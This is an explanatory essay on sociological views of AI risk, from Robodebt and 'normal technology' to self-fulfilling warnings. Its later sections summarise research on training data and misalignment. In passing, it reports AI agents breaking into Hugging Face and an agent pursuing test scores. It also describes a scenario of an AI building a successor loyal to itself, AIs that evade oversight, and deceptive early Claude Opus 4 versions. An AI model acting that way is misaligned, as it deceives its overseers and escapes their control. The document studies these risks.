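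Collins thinks such ignorance is hard to overcome because knowledge belongs mainly to groups, and people pick it up by living among others. He spent years with physicists who study gravitational waves, and eventually they couldn't tell his answers to technical questions from a physicist's. Baum (2020) explains in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that Collins wanted AI to learn the same way, by taking part in society, and doubted that it could master language just by finding patterns in text.

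To test this, Collins had Google Translate turn the cricket phrase "I field at short leg" into other languages and back. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but French returned "I plant with short leg" and Chinese returned "I'm on short legs". Baum got a similar result from Chinese in 2020.

Language models can now explain what a fielder at short leg does, having learned it from text. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Collins had asked for a harder test, with skilled judges and much longer conversations, but fluent language evidently requires less participation in social life than he thought in 2018.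 Most of the experts on general AI whom Baum had asked years before expected that a machine could manage with text or speech alone.

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that the new models learn language in a much more human way than earlier programs did. He now stresses that children learn from their families that lying is wrong long before they can read, whereas language models are trained on text first and companies correct their behavior afterwards. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had the wrong title and date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were other people's books with their titles slightly changed.

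In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) add that experts settle much of what they know in conversation before anyone writes it down. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper that attacked their methods. They ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and considered this kind of attack on relativity out of date. A program that has only the paper's text lacks much of the knowledge the physicists used to judge it.

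Collins and Thorne also discuss a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, which ChatGPT got wrong in 2023 and later models got right. They attribute the improvement to people writing about the mistake in the meantime, or engineers fixing it by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then wrote a new version, which people and models answered very differently, and predicted that models would soon answer it as people do.

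This argument is flawed because it can explain any result. It attributes a model's failures to a lack of understanding and its successes to people who must have supplied the answers. Problems that nobody has written about would make a better test.

Collins's original warning doesn't depend on who is right about this, because people can surrender to a computer whether it is stupid or clever. They may do so more readily if it talks well. His argument is much weaker as a reassurance about extinction, because a program doesn't have to be a full member of society to break into a server.

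### A debt that nobody owed

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows how much the choice of description matters. From 2015 to 2019, it used software to look for welfare overpayments. The software took each recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income the recipient had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. It counts that A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight she claimed, and sends her a debt notice. To disprove the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. The scheme wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

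The software did exactly what officials had designed it to do, though one could tell this as a story about a machine that accused hundreds of thousands of innocent people faster than any human could check. Ministers wanted savings, and officials went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. Officials also made recipients disprove the debts, although the law required the government to prove them.

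| | As a machine threat | As an institutional arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software that makes mistakes on a huge scale | Officials who adopted an unlawful rule and ignored warnings about it |
| Remedy before launch | Test the software and have staff check its results | Get independent legal approval, and make the agency prove each debt |
| Remedy afterwards | Correct the software or switch it off | Refund the money, make appeals easy, and hold the officials to account |
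| What it could miss | Accurate software can apply an unlawful rule | Automation lets a bad rule reach far more people |

The institutional description explains more of what went wrong, because the arithmetic was right and staff who checked it would have found nothing to correct. But the software mattered too, because the same officials applying the same bad rule on paper would have done much less harm. Before the scheme, the department carried out about 20,000 such reviews a year, and automation let it start about that many in a week.

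Robodebt is also an easy case for sociologists, because its software was simple and people were able to stop it. Predictive policing uses statistical software that is harder to check. Rehak reports that its forecasts of where crimes would happen were in some cases right less than 1 percent of the time, and in others disproportionately flagged black neighbourhoods. Even there, police chiefs decide whether to send patrols to the places the software flags.

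### Invention is fast and adoption is slow

The best-known recent version of the sociological argument comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will determine its own future. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

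Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Developers then turn these methods into applications that work reliably enough to sell. Finally, people adopt the applications, and organisations change their jobs, rules and buildings to make good use of them. Invention can be very fast, but they expect adoption across the economy to take decades.

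Electric motors are their main historical example. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about forty years. In medicine, well-founded safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two-thirds of the cases when outside researchers tested it.

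About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, so it seemed to have spread much faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it lightly, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy conclusions on this slower timetable. If dangerous uses spread gradually, society can adapt, so they favour resilience, which means making institutions better at absorbing and correcting failures. Governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for research on risks, strengthen defences where attacks arrive, and require companies to report incidents. For instance, a language model can't detect whether the email it is drafting is ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud across millions of messages. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved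 developers, arguing that this would concentrate power and that one failure could then affect everybody.

They also doubt that a company would give an AI control over anything important before it had done well at less important work. That assumption was easier to accept before 2026, and Pinker has since become less sure of a similar one.

In a guide published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that a normal technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. That November, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a list of shared views. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. Much of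 their disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will come.

The evidence so far fits their distinction between invention and adoption fairly well. METR found AI development speeding up at Anthropic, while most executives still saw no effect at their own firms. But like Nordhaus's tests, this evidence can't show that adoption will stay slow.

### Three manifestos

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard University, offers the concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries" for studying these competing pictures of the future. The term refers to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring. Institutions act on an imaginary when they write laws and budgets, which makes it more than one writer's forecast.

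Oldenburg and Papyshev used the idea to compare three camps in the debate about AI. They asked the same four questions of one text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for people who want to speed up AI, and DAIR's research philosophy (2022) for critics of present harms.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
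| What future does it describe? | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Endless growth and abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities, which can also refuse it |
| Who matters in society, and what values? | All of humanity could lose. Safety and survival come first | Builders and entrepreneurs create progress. Ambition and free markets come first | Communities share authority and resources. Care and justice come first |
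| What are science and technology for? | They can bring great progress, but AI may take them out of human hands | They can solve any material problem | They are political, and should meet needs that communities choose |
| Who can change the outcome? | Governments, if they act together very soon | Entrepreneurs, if regulators leave them alone | Grassroots movements, if they can redistribute power |

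MIRI describes a path to catastrophe that only an international "off switch" for AI development could avert. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory and celebrates individual choice, but he sees technology and free markets as the only route to prosperity. DAIR also rejects determinism and insists that people can decline to build a harmful system. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev find that DAIR treats AI as bound to reproduce existing inequality unless people radically reorganise research and its funding. They add that some critical scholars believe the harms go so deep that reform is futile.

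They conclude that all three camps are determinist, since each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That stretches the word, because a doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and neither is MIRI when it campaigns for a treaty. The comparison does show that in each text only one kind of actor has the power to change course, and there is little about anyone else.

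The finding about fatalism in critical scholarship is the most useful part, because critics usually accuse others of it. But it is based on little evidence, since Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one text per group and describe the result as a snapshot. The texts also had different purposes. DAIR's is mainly about how researchers should treat the communities they work with, while MIRI's presents an argument about extinction. The critics would probably have looked less fatalistic if Oldenburg and Papyshev had chosen a different text, such as DAIR's reply to the pause letter, which demands particular laws.

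Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for determinism in government policy. They criticise the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories in advance, as if the risks would stay the same wherever people used them. This criticism is a little unfair, because the law lets officials revise its list of high-risk uses and requires companies to monitor such systems after they sell them. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't show how any of these ideas reached policymakers.

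The sociologists would like governments to keep systematic records of the harm AI causes, test rules on a small scale, and revise them based on the results. They anticipate the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules by studying accidents. They concede that the comparison with nuclear regulation may not hold. It depends on small failures coming before large ones, and the break-ins of 2026 are some evidence that they do.

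### When institutions can't correct the machines

All these proposals rely on institutions that notice a problem and fix it in time. Australia's institutions took about four years to end Robodebt, even though welfare groups had complained from early on and the software did nothing to hide. Institutions might not have four years to stop an AI that copied itself to other computers or behaved well only while people were watching. A sociologist can answer that people still decide whether to release such a system. But that makes their decision much more important, as people who fear extinction have been saying.

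Slow adoption offers less protection against AI agents than against other software. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages describe organisations that choose to use AI, but Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use the agents that broke into it. AI companies also adopt their own tools as soon as they work, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't delay research on the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences still applies, but defenders may have to work as fast as the attackers.

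The more careful extinction scenarios also include institutions, such as the divided oversight committee in *AI 2027*. That scenario may be wrong about what the AI would do, but it hardly treats AI as a threat from outside society.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes a catastrophe that is compatible with nearly everything sociologists say about AI. In its scenario, people keep adopting AI because it is cheaper and better, and over time they lose their influence over the institutions they live in. This doesn't require a sudden leap in intelligence, a secret plan or an escape.

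The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, companies need workers and customers, and artists and broadcasters need audiences. This dependence gives ordinary people power even where they have no vote. If a government got 80 percent of its revenue from people's wages and spending, a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. But if AI did most of the work and the government got 90 percent of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it could wait out the same strike for years. Kulveit and his colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens.

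Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Losses of influence also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws they want. Kulveit and his colleagues think people could permanently lose control this way, and possibly die, even if each AI did what its owner asked.

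The process may not be inevitable. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in large part because it had strong institutions before the oil money came. Citizens could also use their votes to claim a share of AI's profits while they still have that power. Both points support the sociologists' view that institutions shape what a technology does, but Norway also suggests that people need to build them early.

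Alignment research would not be enough to prevent this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient. Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring how much human influence remains in the economy, culture and government, and limiting how much authority people hand over to AI. Slow adoption would give governments more time to do this, but it would also make each step look small, so a government that waits for an incident might never act.

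## Can warnings about AI help bring about what they warn of?

A prediction can change what happens by changing what people do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable about a healthy bank and a false rumour that it can't pay its depositors. Many depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so this one fails. The rumour was false when it started, but the people who spread it can cite the failure as proof that they were right.

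The sociologist Robert Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, which is close to the AI case, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's preparations with "defensive" ones of its own, and the growing stockpiles help bring about the war.

According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, the philosopher Karl Popper called the same idea the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, Oedipus's parents abandon him as a baby because of a prophecy that he will kill his father. As a result, he doesn't recognise his father when they meet years later, and kills him. Unlike Merton's depositors, who only wanted their money, Oedipus's parents were trying to prevent the outcome they helped to cause.

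Critics argue both that fear of superintelligence helped start the race to build it and that language models learn to misbehave from stories about machines that misbehave.

### From promise to requirement

Researchers in the sociology of expectations, including Harro van Lente and Mads Borup, study how predictions about a technology affect its development. In 1998, van Lente and Arie Rip described how something engineers might do becomes a promise and then a requirement.

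Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast about chips, came true partly because companies planned their spending around it. The forecast didn't bind anyone at first, but once chip makers expected their rivals to keep to its schedule, each of them had to keep to it too. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps setting out what suppliers would need to deliver and when. A threat can work the same way, because a government that expects a rival to build a powerful weapon has a reason to build one first.

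In *Talking AI into Being* (2021), the study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite, Bareis and Katzenbach looked for this process in 14 documents on AI policy from four countries. They found that all four governments present AI as both inevitable and an international race. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that the revolution was already happening, not 50 or 60 years away, and a German strategy included the warning that "the fast beat the slow". The same governments also claim that they can steer AI. Bareis and Katzenbach find this somewhat inconsistent but politically useful, because an urgent and uncertain future gives leaders a reason to intervene and spend money.

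Once ministers have paid for research and promised results, abandoning the plan would damage their reputations. Bareis and Katzenbach write in their abstract that the strategies have a "lock-in function", but in the main text they write only that the strategies "might even lead to lock-in effects". The more cautious wording is better because they analysed the language of the documents and did not measure what governments would have spent without that language. Oldenburg and Papyshev dropped the "might" when they summarised the finding, which made the claim stronger.

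In these strategies, politicians mostly promise growth and security. This shows that they can treat AI as inevitable without believing that it threatens human survival, so warnings about superintelligence are at most one cause of the AI race.

### How fear of AI helped to fund it

The founders of DeepMind met one of their first investors through people who were worried about superintelligence. Shane Legg, one of the three founders, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2010, he and Demis Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, an investor who supported Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel invested in the company.

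Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, distrusted Google's control of it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which they intended to focus more on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to Yudkowsky's institute, led its first large funding round, of $124 million.

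At each step, people responded to a danger by creating or funding another competitor. This closely resembles Merton's account of the two countries, in which every defensive move gives the other side a new reason to hurry.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A discussion thread, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, links to the post as a possible example. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, and he has an interest in presenting his company as the natural result of his critics' ideas. But other accounts confirm that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

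### Did the warnings give governments an appetite for AI?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026), President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* reports that a judge issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March.

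Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, blamed the people who had warned about AI. In an essay that New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes, he compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who has seen only McDonald's advertisements and whose parents then drive past a McDonald's. Rationalists and effective altruists had insisted for years that whoever controls AI controls the future. Mock thinks it was easy to predict what an impulsive government would do with that idea.

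Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, agrees and goes further. He argues that predictions of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity, made them much richer, and encouraged the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. The warnings were more convincing than advertisements because they came from people who seemed independent of the companies, which is roughly the idea behind "criti-hype". Marcus is more cautious about Hegseth's motives, writing that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

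That caution is justified, because the Pentagon wanted AI well before these warnings became prominent. Mock says the campaign has run for at least the last three years. In its February 2019 AI strategy, which Bareis and Katzenbach quote, the Pentagon had already warned that without AI the country would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in 2025, and a military already using a product has ordinary reasons to object when the supplier limits its use.

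The models' abilities also matter. The Trump administration dropped safety testing requirements in January 2025 and later became much more cautious. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computers that officials considered it a threat to national security. Officials can want control over a tool like that without believing in superintelligence, and they opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use it instead of 50.

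Mock is also wrong to say that the people who gave the warnings never considered what a government like this one might do. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* says that AI safety researchers had long worried about a government using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

Marcus and Mock have a stronger case when a warning comes with a call to win the AI race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund based on his forecasts. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The timing doesn't prove that the essay influenced the commission. But both used the technology's power as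 a reason to build it sooner, while the 2023 pause letter used it as a reason to stop.

### What would have happened without the warnings?

Merton invented the bank in his example, so he could say that it would have survived without the rumour. Nobody can be nearly as sure how AI would have developed without the warnings. If superintelligence would have come just as soon anyway, the warnings were not self-fulfilling.

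People who gave the warnings often answer that others would have built advanced AI anyway. They are partly right, because key advances did not depend on fear of superintelligence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network that ran on chips designed for video games, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu were soon bidding for their three-person company. Hinton did not start to warn the public about superintelligence until 2023. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while trying to improve machine translation.

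However, warnings may still have sped up a technology that was coming anyway. OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they were afraid of Google. Google had already built a chatbot but had not released it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to bring out its own. Without OpenAI, the public race might have started a year or more later, though another company could have set it off.

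Defenders can also argue that the warnings produced research that would otherwise not exist. Suppose the warnings brought a dangerous AI forward from year 20 to year 17, but raised the number of people working on how to control it from 10 to 300. Those people would have done 5,100 person-years of work by the time the AI arrived, compared with 200 without the warnings. But there would also be three fewer years to develop treaties and competent regulators, which take years however many researchers there are.

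Research on how to control AI can also speed up its development. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences, which they hoped would help make AI safe. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky did not want OpenAI to exist. He has written that its launch badly damaged humanity's chances by replacing a spirit of cooperation with a contest over who would control AI. This is a good answer to the accusation that he promotes the industry, but not to the charge that his warnings helped create it, because people who bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy seldom intend the result.

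### Can a language model learn to be bad from stories?

Merton thought self-fulfilling prophecies occurred only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, does not change its orbit. Language models may be an exception, because they learn from text, and some of that text describes what AI will do.

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this possibility in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. If someone then tells it that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what an AI assistant would do. If most of the AIs in its training data deceive people and resist shutdown, it may predict that this one will too. A language model produces the assistant's words by predicting them, so that prediction could shape how it behaves. Turner said the idea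 was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

An earlier experiment showed that a model can act on a description of itself. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on text describing an invented chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. When they told a model that it was Pangolin, it could answer in German, although they had given it no examples of Pangolin's answers.

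Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested Turner's idea by training four versions of a language model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The versions differed in what they read about AI:

- The ordinary version read normal web text.
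- The filtered version read text without most discussion of AI, or of evil non-human characters such as HAL 9000 from the film *2001*. The filter removed about 9 percent of the documents.
- The third version read normal text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which AIs behave badly.
- The fourth read normal text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which AIs behave well in dangerous situations.

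The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had used Claude to write the scenarios from texts about AI safety. One scenario comes from *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. The model has to choose between doing the same and building a successor loyal to its developers. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The team held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover.

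| Version | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over almost completely to the other scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. They raised misaligned choices by only six points where the documents matched the test, and made no difference elsewhere. The ordinary model did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance, so the bad examples could not make it look much worse unless it actively preferred misaligned actions.

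Filtering made a larger difference, but the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so the result can't show that the hostile stories were to blame. Many of the good examples also describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so a model may learn more from a frightening story that ends well than from no story at all.

### Does later training erase the effect?

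Before releasing a pretrained model, companies give it post-training, in which it learns from example conversations and people's preferences to be a helpful and safe assistant. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, and the benefit of the good examples remained. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version.

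The harm did not survive post-training in the same way. The version trained on text about bad AIs then did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They have no clear explanation for these patterns.

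*Alignment Pretraining* was peer reviewed and accepted as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, but peer review doesn't normally involve repeating the experiments. Because pretraining is expensive, the team trained each version of the model only once. They varied the wording of the questions but couldn't tell how much the results would change if they trained the same model again.

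These models are also very different from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A model that picks the right answer in a two-line quiz may still act differently during a long task with real tools, and Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to test this. Leading companies also use far more post-training, including reinforcement learning on difficult problems, which the experiment left out. That could remove the effect. But Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that what a model learns in pretraining becomes harder to change as models get bigger. METR's account of the July attack doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because an agent can learn to pursue a test score from the rewards it gets in training, whatever it has read.

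Something similar happened by accident in a commercial model. In its May 2025 technical documentation for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that early versions sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of the company's own research papers. Transcripts from that research had got into the training data. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem with further training. However, the transcripts showed a model actually reasoning and deceiving, so the incident is weaker evidence about the effects of essays and novels.

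Readers of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* disagreed about whether people should write less about dangerous AI. One thought self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of tokens. Another wanted websites to block AI companies from collecting such discussions.

The companies can do much more than the writers, because they choose the training data. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding about 500 million tokens of good examples late in pretraining, less than 0.1 percent of the total. Models trained on these examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. If the method works as well on large models, asking people to stop discussing AI risk would be a much worse option, because it would make other problems harder to find and fix.

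### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Turner asked AI companies to act quickly if experiments confirmed his idea. If the companies do so and their models behave well, people may conclude that he worried about nothing. Merton mentioned this opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy in a footnote and called it the "suicidal prophecy". Also known as a self-defeating prophecy, it is a prediction that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

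The year 2000 computer problem is a good example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they would calculate the age of someone born in 1960 as 0 minus 60. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Many people then decided the problem had been a hoax.

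A warning is followed by disaster only if the danger is real and people ignore it. If the danger is imaginary or people act on the warning, the outcomes look much the same afterwards. A successful warning is therefore easy to mistake for a false alarm, and someone who gave a false alarm can just as easily claim to have prevented a disaster.

The best way to tell them apart is to look at places where people did not act. In 2000, a British hospital computer with an unrepaired date fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. The fault could therefore hurt people. But countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had prepared much less than the United States, also had few serious failures. The warning seems to have been right about the fault but to have overstated the damage it would do.

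Nobody can make that comparison for human extinction, because there is no second world in which people ignored the warnings, but it is possible for smaller dangers. Nobody will see what the model OpenAI held back in September 2026 would have done if released, but other companies will probably release models of similar ability, some with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's decision will look wise if those models cause serious harm, and more like a false alarm if they don't.

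Marcus worries that people who have heard too many false alarms won't listen when real AGI arrives. Warnings that prevent harm could have the same effect if the public mistakes them for false alarms. Before acting on a warning, companies could reduce that risk by publishing what they expect to go wrong without the precaution and how an outsider could check.
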